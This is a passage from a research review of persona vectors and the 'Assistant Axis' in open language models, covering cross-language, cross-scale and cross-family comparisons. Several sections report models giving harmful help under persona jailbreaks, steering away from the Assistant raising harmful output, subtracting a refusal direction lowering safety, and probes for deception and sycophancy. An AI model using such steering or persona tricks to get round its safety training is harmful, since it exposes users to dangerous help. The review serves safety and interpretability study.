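| 0.1% to 1% | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Under 0.1% | 0.577 | 0.713 |

Languages look more alike in the last column, so even the size of the language effect depends on the method.

Yoo and colleagues tested several more mundane explanations for the correlation with web share. Filtering could have produced it, because the judge accepted 82% of answers as fully in character in the languages with the most web text but only 38% in those with the least. However, the correlation was unchanged when they included the rejected answers. Similarity of vocabulary to English did not explain it. Tokenization explained part of it, because Qwen splits less common languages into more and shorter pieces. The trend also appeared in Gemma 2 27B (correlation 0.83) and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B (0.48).

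The main remaining doubt is the quality of the translations, which no human checked. Poor translations are probably most common in the languages with the least web text, and they could produce the same pattern.

Chinese doesn't fit the trend. It has one of the largest shares of web text, but its axis had a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one. It was also the longest axis, meaning the Assistant and the roles were unusually far apart. Yoo and colleagues suggest that post-training may have made Qwen's Chinese Assistant partly a rule-follower, since Qwen models refuse or give false answers on politically sensitive topics in Chinese. This is speculative, but if it is right, a developer's post-training choices can change the axis considerably, and developers of frontier models make different choices.

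Sentiment appears to depend less on language than the Assistant persona does. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared sentiment directions from single languages with one pooled across languages, in Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.2 models. The reported similarities were all about 0.94 or higher, even for Javanese. Comparing with a pooled direction raises these similarities somewhat, but the difference from the Assistant persona still appears to hold.

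Settings calibrated in English also transfer poorly to other languages. Activation capping, a proposed safeguard, raises an activation's projection on the Assistant Axis whenever it falls below a chosen floor. Qwen's default Assistant state fell below the English floor in all 30 other languages, so the safeguard would interfere with ordinary answers. The floor is close to the English Assistant's average projection, so even a small shift can put another language below it.

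### Traits that group together in behavior but not in activations

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied how strengthening one of a model's traits affects the others in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. In an early version of the project, they fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each toward a different trait, and measured how far the average activation at layer 31 moved on 50 neutral prompts.

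A direction common to all the traits accounted for about 52% of the length of each shift. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosine similarities, even for traits that behaved as opposites. After the researchers removed the shared direction, those opposites were no further apart than random pairs.

They also used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of traits that rise and fall together. They found six groups in the models' behavior, but only one, which they call Empathy, reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

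Someone comparing fine-tuned models could therefore mistake a general effect of fine-tuning for a shared persona. A vector that contrasts a trait with its opposite avoids some of this problem, but the Assistant Axis is more prone to it, because it retains anything common to all role-play. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), SAE features that turned the model's text toward storytelling also moved its activations along an Assistant-versus-roleplay axis, so the axis may partly measure whether the model is writing a story.

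The activation test was limited because it covered one 8-billion-parameter model and used neutral prompts, which give a model trained to be spiteful few chances to show spite. The six groups were also not very stable. With a revised dataset and newer models, Hunter and colleagues found three groups. These appeared in Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which is evidence for shared structure in behavior, at least under the same procedure.

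The newer experiments also compared the influence of the method with that of the model. The researchers strengthened traits through system prompts, examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The side effects of supervised fine-tuning in one model correlated more strongly with its side effects in the other models (0.71) than with the side effects of system prompts (0.58) or reinforcement learning (0.42) in the same model. A skeptic would expect this, but the agreement across models could also come from their shared training examples. The judge is a less likely source, since a second judge's scores for 1,200 answers correlated with the first's at 0.92.

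Hunter and colleagues also tested the idea that models inherit their traits from people. They had Claude Opus 5.5 predict the side effects of fine-tuning from known correlations among human personality traits, and the correlation between its predictions and the real side effects was only 0.32. For example, training models to be cooperative made them care less about the user and comply more often with harmful requests. A modest correlation is not surprising, because many of the traits have only loose human counterparts. Hunter and colleagues call the persona selection model "directionally correct" but far from a complete explanation.

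### Where persona coordinates help detection

If persona directions mostly reflected the materials used to find them, they should be of little use on other data. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) tested this with probes for deception and sycophancy. A probe trained on one dataset often fails on another because it has learned quirks of the first.

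For deception, the researchers had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They then trained probes on each answer's position along the first three principal components of the characters' vectors, so the probes used three numbers per answer instead of thousands. They did the same for sycophancy with ten characters.

Across five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, this usually helped when the training and test data came from different datasets, especially where ordinary probes had done badly. It sometimes hurt when both came from the same dataset. Both results make sense if the three coordinates leave out details that are useful in one dataset and misleading in another. Coordinates built from deceptive and sycophantic characters together also helped probes transfer between the two behaviors.

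The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Probes transferred well within each cluster and poorly between them, though persona coordinates narrowed the gap. A single "sycophancy vector" may therefore depend on which kind of sycophancy its questions bring out. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters are distinct personas or artifacts of how they built the axis. Ordinary probes, which don't use the axis, showed the same split. This makes an artifact of the axis less likely, but the clusters could still reflect how the datasets were made.

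These results show that persona directions can capture something beyond their original prompts, but they are weaker evidence about other models. Mahadik and Skapars chose the characters by hand after exploring several sets, and both of their models were Llamas. The comparison with Llama 3 8B was not an independent replication, because the 8B model's axes relied on text from the 3-billion-parameter model.

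### How far content and steering answer the objection

One reply to the skeptic is that axes can point in different directions and still represent much the same thing. Yoo and colleagues examined their axes with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a direction makes a model more likely to produce. In 30 of the 31 languages, all except Chinese, the best match was a noun for something offered or prescribed, such as "recommendations" (15 languages) or "policies" (11).

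This suggests that most of the axes still encode something assistant-like, but the evidence is weak. Several of the 50 questions ask about government or economic policy, so "policies" may partly reflect how the Assistant answers those questions. The best match in Swahili was "subsidies", which does not obviously describe a helpful assistant.

Steering experiments provide a stronger reply because their evidence is causal. Yoo and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B harmful requests in nine languages and told it to play an amoral chatbot. Without steering, it gave clear help with 51% of the requests. Steering toward the Assistant reduced this to 23%, and steering away raised it to 58%. When they steered away, using each language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than using the English axis. The difference was statistically significant but small, so the English axis can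 still be useful for steering in a language whose own axis differs considerably from it.

Cosine similarity also predicts steering effects poorly in other settings. *PRISM* (2026) studied language-specific vectors in models that call outside software tools. In a Qwen model, the Spanish vector changed the measured outcome by 87 percentage points in Portuguese, while the Portuguese vector changed it by 62 points in Spanish. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference.

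Lu and colleagues found that steering away from the Assistant made all three of their models more likely to take on another identity. They used a different judge for this test, DeepSeek-V3, so the result does not depend on the judge that helped build the axis. But Qwen tended to invent a human life for itself, while Gemma tended to take on nonhuman characters and Llama did both about equally.

Steering with persona vectors reliably changes a model's answers to new questions, which it should not do if the vectors were merely artifacts of the method. The random and shuffled vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried in OLMo had almost no effect. The same method also doesn't produce identical results in every model, since Gemma's second component differs from those of Qwen and Llama.

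But successful steering in two models does not show that they share a persona geometry. Three quite different "evil" vectors all worked for steering OLMo, so vectors that work in two models could represent different versions of the trait. The evidence gives a developer good reason to try the method on a frontier model, but much less reason to expect the persona geometry, or a threshold for monitoring personas, to match an open model's.

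## The view that scale and frontier training change what is found

Proponents of a third view accept that persona directions are real, and may be shared among small open models, but doubt that they look the same in frontier models. Frontier models are generally larger than the models researchers usually test. Many large models also run only part of the network for each token, and developers train their best models to reason at length and use tools for hours. Any of these differences could change how a model represents personas.

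Lu and colleagues acknowledge that none of their three models was a frontier model, though they were the largest the team had the resources to run. All three were dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Lu and colleagues also describe the models as lacking reasoning training, and they switched off Qwen 3 32B's thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. Switching the mode off doesn't undo the training that taught Qwen to reason, so the model may still show some effects of that training, although this experiment cannot reveal them.

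### Model size

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that a model with fixed capacity can represent more by reusing the same machinery for many characters and reserving only a few directions for the differences among them. If so, a larger model could have room for more directions. Distinctions that a small model blurs, such as cold versus cruel, might get their own directions.

At first sight, the figures from Lu and colleagues fit this idea:

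| Model | Role vectors | Components needed for 70% of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

But each model also comes from a different developer, with its own data, architecture and post-training. Because the table includes only one size per family, either size or family could explain the results. Qwen needs twice as many components as Gemma with only about a fifth more parameters, so something other than size probably matters.

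The procedure could also contribute. A role vector may be computed from as few as ten answers, and noise in the vectors spreads the variation over extra components. Models also differ in how often they answer only partly in character, and those answers get separate vectors. If partly and fully in-character answers differ mainly along one direction, a model that often gives both would need fewer components.

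Comparing sizes within one family removes some of these problems. Hollowell (2026) did this for emotions rather than personas in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, using the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Hollowell ran the same 205,200 short stories, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to depict 171 emotions, through all six models and extracted a vector for each emotion about two-thirds of the way through the network.

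Larger models spread the emotions over more directions. In the base models, the first principal component's share of the variation fell from 31.6% to 29.8% to 26.7% as size increased, and it fell by a similar amount in the post-trained models. Hollowell had predicted a rise. At every size, however, the component still ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and its correlation with people's ratings of pleasantness stayed between 0.71 and 0.78.

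The participation ratio measures this spread. If the components have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 1 when one component carries all the variation and k when k components share it equally. In the base models it rose from 6.9 at 2 billion parameters to 8.4 at 27 billion, so a more than tenfold increase in size added about a fifth to the effective number of dimensions. The component counts from Lu and colleagues differ almost fivefold, from 4 to 19, between models whose sizes differ less than threefold. Size alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for that difference, although the two measures are not interchangeable and characters may behave differently from emotions.

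The arrangement of the emotions barely changed with model size. For each pair of models, Hollowell fitted a map that could only rotate and rescale the vectors, then used it to predict emotions left out of the fitting. Across all 15 pairs, all but one of the 2,565 predictions landed closest to the right emotion. This is less impressive than it sounds, because in a version of the test that used different stories for the two models, simple word counts did as well as the fitted maps, matching about 88% of the emotions.

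Comparing Gemma 2 models does not isolate the effect of size either, because Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions to imitate a larger model and trained the 27-billion version from scratch. In the smaller models, a typical emotion vector pointed toward the word for its emotion from the first layer onward. In the 27-billion models, it did so only from halfway through the network. Size or training could explain the difference. The choice of layer also matters. Moving up one layer in the smallest base model changed one of Hollowell's measures almost as much as moving from 2 to 27 billion parameters did.

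Jeong's comparison of small models suggests that family matters more than size. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had the most similar emotion tables of any pair from different families or generations (correlation 0.92), although one is 2.7 times the size of the other. The lowest correlation among the models with well-spread activations was 0.74. The two Llamas are unusually closely related, though, since Meta made the smaller one by pruning the larger and then training it partly on larger Llamas' predictions. Jeong also found that activations were less tightly bunched around one direction in larger models (correlation with size −0.88). But the twelve models came in only six sizes, nearly all from different families.

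Jeong's most useful warning for studies of scale is that changing the method can matter more than changing the model. The main comparison used vectors from text that the models read. When the vectors came from text the models wrote, the results correlated with the original ones at only 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.09 in Mistral 7B. Storing the weights at 8 bits per number instead of 16, with nothing else changed, reduced the correlation with the original results to 0.53 in Llama and 0.22 in Mistral.

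Precision is a particular problem because researchers often compress large models to fit them in memory. Some models are already compressed when they are released. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, notes that OpenAI releases gpt-oss with its expert weights in a 4-bit format. Researchers who compare a compressed large model with an uncompressed small one could therefore mistake an effect of compression for an effect of size.

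Evidence is mixed on whether steering works better in larger models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open base models. It classed 5 of 23 sets of concepts as steerable at 160 million parameters and 9 at 6.9 billion, with little gain beyond 2.8 billion. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering for refusal had less effect in larger models, possibly because the extra computation in later layers outweighed the added vector. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting how steering would affect a frontier model.

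### Mixture-of-experts design

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. According to *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts per layer and uses four per token, so each token uses only about 5.1 billion of the model's roughly 120 billion parameters.

In simplified form, the router scores each expert e by how well the activation h matches a vector wₑ. It keeps the k highest-scoring experts and adds their weighted outputs to the residual stream:

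sₑ = wₑ · h

h ← h + Σ gₑEₑ(h)

Here Eₑ(h) is an expert's output, gₑ is a weight based on its score, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. All tokens still share one residual stream, so persona vectors can exist as they do in a dense model. But the model might use different experts for a pirate persona than for an auditor persona. Part of the difference between them would then lie in which weights the model uses, and a single direction might capture it poorly.

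Steering may also become less predictable. Adding c·v to the activation changes an expert's score by c(wₑ · v). A small c may leave the same experts selected, while a slightly larger one replaces an expert and abruptly changes the output.

Researchers disagree about how much routing matters. *RARE* (2026) found that routing changed relatively little when a model responded differently to a query on the same topic, and recommends steering without disturbing the router. It reports consistent gains across six open mixture-of-experts (MoE) models on harmfulness, truthfulness and factual editing, but did not test personas. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) instead forces tokens through chosen experts while keeping each expert's input the same, so any change in the output must come from the routing. It also describes an unsettled debate over whether experts really specialize or only appear to because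 the router follows the geometry of the activations.

Steering can avoid directly affecting the router if v's projection onto the span of the router's weight vectors is removed, so that wₑ · v = 0 for every expert. This usually rules out only a small share of the available dimensions. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and activations with 2,048 entries, so the condition rules out at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions at any one layer. If a persona vector lost most of its effect after this step, that would be good evidence that the persona depends on routing.

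It isn't obvious which dense model to compare with an MoE model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active at a time, and *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimates that it performs like a dense model of about 8.5 billion. Dense and MoE models can also differ in the size of their activations. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest activation in the dense Qwen3-32B was 23 times as large as the largest in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Peak values can be very different from typical ones, but reusing a raw steering strength or threshold from the dense model would still be risky.

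*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) is the closest published look at persona space in a large open MoE model. The model was Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. Costa and Vicente gave it 1,000 short persona descriptions, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt in all 94 layers. They did this for the original model and for versions fine-tuned on insecure or secure code.

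At the final layer, the participation ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model. Training on secure code also lowered it, but by about 7 percentage points less. Averaged over all layers, the difference between the two was only half a point. Each kind of training was run only once, so it is hard to know how consistent the effect is.

The experiment shows that outside researchers can study persona geometry at this size. But Costa and Vicente did not extract an Assistant Axis, steer the model, or compare its arrangement of personas with a dense model's. They also measured activations before the model had written anything in character.

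An informal LessWrong post, *moe routing distinguishes self referential from generic*, covers several of the largest open models: a 397-billion-parameter Qwen, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.1, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b. For each model, at least one statistical test showed a difference in routing between text about the model itself and generic text. This is weak evidence about personas because the post reports different tests for different models, and a difference in routing by subject matter need not reflect a difference in character.

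### Training to reason

Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier post-training would make models less like their base versions. Reinforcement learning for reasoning could have this effect, because it mainly rewards correct final answers, whether or not the preceding text resembles what a human character would write.

Reasoning also makes persona vectors harder to define. If a model reasons for 2,000 tokens and then answers in 200, reasoning makes up 91% of an average over all the tokens, so the vector may mostly reflect how the model plans. Averaging over only the answer leaves out whatever character the model expresses while reasoning.

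In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) studied persona vectors for eight problem-solving roles, including a planner, a verifier and an arbiter that commits to an answer. They extracted the vectors from final answers, then tracked them through the reasoning in one ordinary model and three trained to reason. They measured how many independent directions the eight vectors effectively spanned. They also tried to improve the models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by steering toward or away from particular roles at particular paragraphs.

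| Model | Reasoning model | Effective directions, out of 8 | Accuracy without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | No | 3.74 | 63.3%, 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Yes | 2.83 | 62.3%, 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Yes | 2.68 | 53.0%, 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Yes | 1.85 | 44.4%, 48.8% |

The vectors overlapped more in the reasoning models. The two Qwen models are the best comparison because they share a base model. However, DeepSeek made its version by training on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

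The vectors followed a sensible sequence, with the interpreter strongest at the start and the arbiter strongest at the end. But they were not clearly better than random directions at predicting whether an answer was correct, so most of their predictive value may have nothing to do with the roles. The large drop in Phi-4's accuracy is another reason to be cautious about reusing a steering recipe in a new reasoning model.

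Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest test of persona vectors in a mixture-of-experts reasoning model. The model, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active, and always reasons before answering. Steering could amplify 18 of the 53 traits in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 28 in the dense Qwen3-8B. The average gain was smaller in gpt-oss-20b for all four groups of traits.

Other results were similar across the two models. Of 17 traits related to clinical conversations, the same six were strong by default in both, including empathy and trustworthiness. Steering most often worked best at layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 of 24 in gpt-oss-20b, which are 56% and 63% of the way through. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as a difference in organization, but it is small given that only five layers were tested per model.

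Reasoning may also interrupt a persona shift. With Zeng and colleagues' borrowed "evil" vector, gpt-oss-20b sometimes began reasoning toward harmful content but then refused. This could be because OpenAI trained the model to consult safety policies while reasoning. A monitor might detect a strong shift toward evil in a model that goes on to refuse, so a threshold from a model that answers immediately could raise false alarms in one that reasons first.

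None of these differences can be attributed to reasoning or to the mixture-of-experts architecture, because the two models also differ in family, size and other post-training. The study also lacked random-vector controls and used gpt-oss-20b to judge its own answers.

### Training for long work with tools

Developers also train models to write code, run it, read the results and try again, sometimes for hours. The default Assistant in such a model may resemble an engineer finishing a job more than a consultant answering a question.

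This could change the Assistant Axis even if every other persona stayed the same, because the axis runs from the average role to the default Assistant. If training moves only the default Assistant, by δ, the old axis a becomes a + δ. If δ is as long as a and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the old and new axes is 1/√2, or about 0.71. PC1 would not change, because it depends only on the roles. Researchers should therefore compare both directions before concluding that a model's whole persona space has changed.

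Tool use also fills the context with code, logs and search results, which may weaken the influence of earlier conversation on the persona. Lu and colleagues' synthetic conversations had at most 15 turns, far fewer than in the long coding sessions where a developer might worry about drift.

There is little direct evidence about personas during agentic work. Zeng and colleagues tested nine traits of AI agents, such as resourceful and goal-oriented, in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. All nine were strong by default in both models, and steering raised their scores by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. They conclude that agentic behavior is part of the models' default way of working. That is plausible, but traits that already score highly have little room to rise. The models also only described what they would do in a situation and had no tools to use.

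### Which models remain untested

No published study appears to have extracted an Assistant Axis from an MoE model, or from any model while it was reasoning. Anthropic has extracted persona vectors in one frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, but outsiders cannot repeat that work. Among open models, the evidence on large, MoE and reasoning systems is patchy:

| Models | Design | What researchers have measured inside them |
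|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Dense; Qwen's thinking off | Assistant Axis, persona space and steering |
| Three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters | Dense, reasoning | Eight problem-solving vectors and steering |
| gpt-oss-20b | MoE, reasoning | Vectors for most of 53 traits and steering |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | MoE | Spread of 1,000 personas before the answer |
| gpt-oss-120b, Qwen 397B, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.1 and R1 | MoE | Routing of text about the model itself |

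No persona vectors appear to have been published for the models in the last row or for Moonshot's Kimi K2. These models range from about 120 billion to a trillion parameters and are much closer to frontier systems in design than the three that Lu and colleagues used. Dense models above 70 billion parameters also appear to be untested.

### A study that could separate the explanations

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family would be a good place to start because it includes both dense and MoE models in several sizes. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) pairs them by roughly equal numbers of active parameters: 4B with 35B-A3B, 9B with 122B-A10B, and 27B with 397B-A17B. (The number after the A is the active parameters in billions.)

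Comparing a single pair of MoE and dense models would not be enough, because the results differed between pairs. In the middle-sized pair, the MoE model did better on all nine measures of emotional conversation. In the largest pair, the dense model did better on four and tied on five. The smallest pair had too little usable data to compare.

Some Qwen3.5 models can also run with thinking on or off, as they did in *Position, Role or Label?*. Comparing the two modes would test the effect of writing out the reasoning without changing the weights. Researchers could test the effect of the training itself by comparing the Think and Instruct versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, which share a base model according to *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026).

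| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Dense Qwen3.5 at 4B, 9B and 27B | Persona space changes steadily with size |
| Mixture of experts | The three dense and MoE pairs | A similar change in every pair |
| Writing out reasoning | One model with thinking on and off | The answer vectors change |
| Reasoning training | OLMo 3.1 32B Think and Instruct | A larger change than between repeated runs |
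| Tool training | One model before and after it | The default Assistant moves relative to the roles |

The last comparison requires a developer to release checkpoints from before and after tool training. In every comparison, researchers should use the same roles, questions, number of answers per role and numerical precision, and examine every layer rather than choosing one. Each model should write its own answers and also read a common set written by another model. If two models differ only on their own answers, they may just be playing the characters differently. If they also differ on the common set, the difference is more likely to be in how they represent the characters.

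They should also repeat the extraction within each model, to learn how much the results vary by chance. Lu and colleagues' full method requires 330,000 role-played answers per model, which would be expensive for a model with 397 billion parameters. A smaller set may be enough at first, as it was for Yoo and colleagues in English.

The size comparison should include a second model family, because a trend in Qwen3.5 could reflect how Alibaba trains its smaller models. Gemma 3 is a practical choice because *Persona Non Grata* (2026) already extracted persona steering vectors from its 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

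## Whether different model families share the same persona axes

Comparing open models from different developers is the closest available substitute for inspecting the internals of a closed model. A direction that Google's, Alibaba's and Meta's models all share is more likely to appear in a frontier model than one found in a single family.

### Three families and the same 275 roles

Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play the same 275 roles, so they could correlate the models' role scores on each principal component.

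| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and either | What the component separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 | All three: fantastical roles (bard, ghost) from professional ones (reviewer, consultant) |
| PC2 | 0.89 | Below 0.61 | Qwen and Llama: collective beings (hive, swarm) from individuals (teenager, amateur). Gemma: informal roles (chef, bartender) from systematic ones (theorist, synthesizer) |
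| PC3 | 0.56 | Near zero | Qwen: caregiver from hacker. Llama: idealist from robot. Gemma: archaeologist from teacher |

Agreement on PC1 is very high across models from three companies, although the shared role list may have inflated it, as explained earlier. The PC2 result for Qwen and Llama could also depend on a few unusual roles, such as hive, swarm and egregore (a mind formed by a group), because extreme points strongly affect a correlation. Recomputing the correlation without those roles would be an easy check.

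The models' components are more similar for traits than for roles. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, all correlations between models on the first three components were at least 0.70. On the first component, Gemma and Qwen matched best (0.93). Their component ran from calm to edgy, while Llama's ran from agreeable to antagonistic. On the third component, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.91, and Gemma correlated with each of them at above 0.72.

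This may be because trait vectors, unlike role vectors, contrast a trait with its opposite, which cancels much of a model's general style. How much Gemma differs from other models therefore depends partly on whether researchers ask it to express roles or traits.

### Where the default Assistant sits

Lu and colleagues rescaled each component so that the most extreme roles lay at 0 and 1, then measured how far the default Assistant was from the nearer end. The distance was 0.03 on PC1 and between 0.27 and 0.50 (the exact middle) on the next nine components. They had computed the components from the roles alone, so the method did not force the Assistant to one end of PC1.

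Generalist was among the five roles closest to the Assistant in all three models. The closest traits varied more and included calm and methodical in Gemma, pensive and educational in Qwen, and strategic and patient in Llama.

Even so, Lu and colleagues advise against relying on PC1 to find the Assistant in a new model, because it failed in a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B. There, PC1 did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default Assistant did not lie at one end. Llama 3.1 70B has the same developer and size as Llama 3.3 70B, so agreement among three families did not guarantee agreement between two releases within one of them.

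This is why they recommend defining the Assistant Axis as a contrast vector instead. In the three main models, that vector's cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer. Those similarities are high for vectors with thousands of entries, but 0.71 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

By definition, the contrast vector points from the average role to the Assistant, so it can't fail the way PC1 did. Evidence that models share the axis therefore has to come from the vector's effects.

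### Steering away brings out different characters

To test the axis causally, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. When models take on these roles, their answers normally still identify them as an AI. The researchers combined four prompts per role with five questions, such as "What is your name?" and "Where did you come from?", and steered the models by different amounts. A judge model classified each answer as coming from the Assistant, a human character, a nonhuman one or a mystical voice.

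Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to lose their usual identity, but they replaced it with different kinds of character. Qwen mostly produced human characters, such as an economist born in São Paulo and a debugger named Alex Carter with over a decade of experience. Gemma tended to produce software-like or mystical names. Llama produced both human and nonhuman characters and was the most likely to take on a new identity.

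With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama produced theatrical, poetic prose. Gemma, playing a judge, described itself as the gavel and the scale of justice. Qwen's output also became mystical at the strongest steering, though it often still included invented human backgrounds.

This pattern makes sense if the models share one end of the axis more than the other. The Assistant end is a fairly specific character that all three developers trained for. The opposite end is an average over hundreds of roles, and that average need not be the same character in every model.

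Steering toward the Assistant had more consistent effects. The researchers used 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that told the model to adopt a persona likely to help with harmful requests. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of answers were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a persona. Steering significantly reduced harmful answers in all three models. The steered models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

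### Anchor projection

Role scores can show that two models arrange characters similarly, but they don't provide a vector that works in a new model. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) proposes a way to get such a vector using 300 ordinary prompts as reference points, called anchors. The anchors come from 15 benchmarks covering subjects such as reasoning, film reviews and safety.

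First, they run the anchors through a model and record the activation aᵢ at the last token of each. They subtract the average activation μ over all the anchors. Any direction v in that model can then be described by its cosine similarity with each anchor:

pᵢ = cos(aᵢ − μ, v), for i = 1 to 300

The result is a list of 300 numbers for a model of any width, such as 3,584 or 4,096 entries per token, and entry 12 refers to the same prompt in every list. In the earlier example, two models differed only in the order of their entries, and their Assistant Axes had a cosine similarity of −0.92. Their anchor lists would be identical, because the anchors' entries would be reordered in the same way.

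Next, they average the lists from n source models to get a shared description of the direction:

c = (p⁽¹⁾ + … + p⁽ⁿ⁾) / n

Finally, they build a vector in a new model from that model's own responses to the anchors. If uᵢ is the unit vector from the new model's average activation toward its activation for anchor i, the new vector is

v′ = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + c₃₀₀u₃₀₀

rescaled to length 1. Anchors that align with the behavior in the source models pull the vector toward them, and anchors that oppose it push the vector away. The new model never has to see examples of the behavior. This step does not exactly reverse the first one, since it favors directions along which many anchors differ.

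Kim and Han tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B, with ten directions. For the same direction, pairs among the first four models had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 in anchor coordinates. Gemma's average similarity to those four was 0.19. Results for five of the directions show how uneven the departure was:

| Direction | Contrast | Among the other four | Gemma with each of them |
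|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Math problems and other questions | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.62 to 0.63 |
| Refusal | Harmful and benign requests | 0.87 to 0.94 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Sycophancy | Sycophantic and other text | 0.75 to 0.89 | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Factual | Knowledge and opinion questions | 0.71 to 0.93 | −0.14 to −0.11 |
| Science | Hard science and nonscience questions | 0.41 to 0.72 | −0.11 to −0.03 |

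These directions are mostly behaviors and topics, not characters. The other five are toxicity, sentiment, anger versus joy, and two kinds of social bias. The researchers also measured activations at the end of a prompt, before the models had written anything, so the models were reading text rather than playing a character. Some contrasts mix several differences. The toxicity direction, for example, comes from comparing toxic online comments with news items, which differ in genre as well as rudeness. The result is good evidence that four families represent such distinctions similarly, but only indirect evidence about personas.

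The 0.79 may be somewhat high, because Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximize similarity across families. This choice probably didn't matter much, since their detection scores were about as good when they used the same relative depth in every model. Several benchmarks also supplied both anchors and test directions, although no single prompt served as both.

### Using translated directions in a new model

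For detection, Kim and Han trained simple classifiers on the anchor coordinates of four models and tested them on the fifth. One classifier predicted which of the ten categories a prompt came from. When the fifth model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, its accuracy averaged 83%, compared with 10% for guessing. Separate classifiers predicted whether a prompt belonged to the positive or negative side of each direction. Their average AUROC, the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.95. When the fifth model was Gemma, the figures were 16% and 0.74.

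They also tried steering Mistral with a refusal direction built from the other four models. They compared it with a direction extracted from Mistral itself and with a random one. The table gives the share of answers that a safety classifier, LlamaGuard 3, rated safe on two sets of prompts that had played no part in finding the direction:

| Prompts | Direction | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
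|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Translated | 54% | 86% | 100% |
| XSTest | Mistral's own | 39% | 86% | 94% |
| XSTest | Random | 86% | 86% | 88% |
| JailbreakBench | Translated | 22% | 33% | 65% |
| JailbreakBench | Mistral's own | 10% | 33% | 54% |
| JailbreakBench | Random | 40% | 33% | 47% |

The main result is a shift of 0.46 on XSTest, the difference between 54% and 100%. Most of that shift comes from making the model less safe, since adding the vector improved on the unsteered model by only 14 percentage points. On JailbreakBench, adding the vector raised the score by 32 points, but a random direction raised it by 14. "Refusal" is an imprecise name for the measure, because a harmless answer counts as safe even if the model didn't refuse.

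Still, the translated direction clearly had a specific effect, and on these prompts it worked about as well as Mistral's own. It was weaker for other behaviors, with slightly less than half the effect of Mistral's own direction for sentiment and for anger versus joy. At full strength, steering in any direction, even a random one, cut accuracy on math problems from 64% to 15% or less.

### Shared parts in different places

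Two models could have similar persona directions but produce them by different means. Two studies looked at the components involved.

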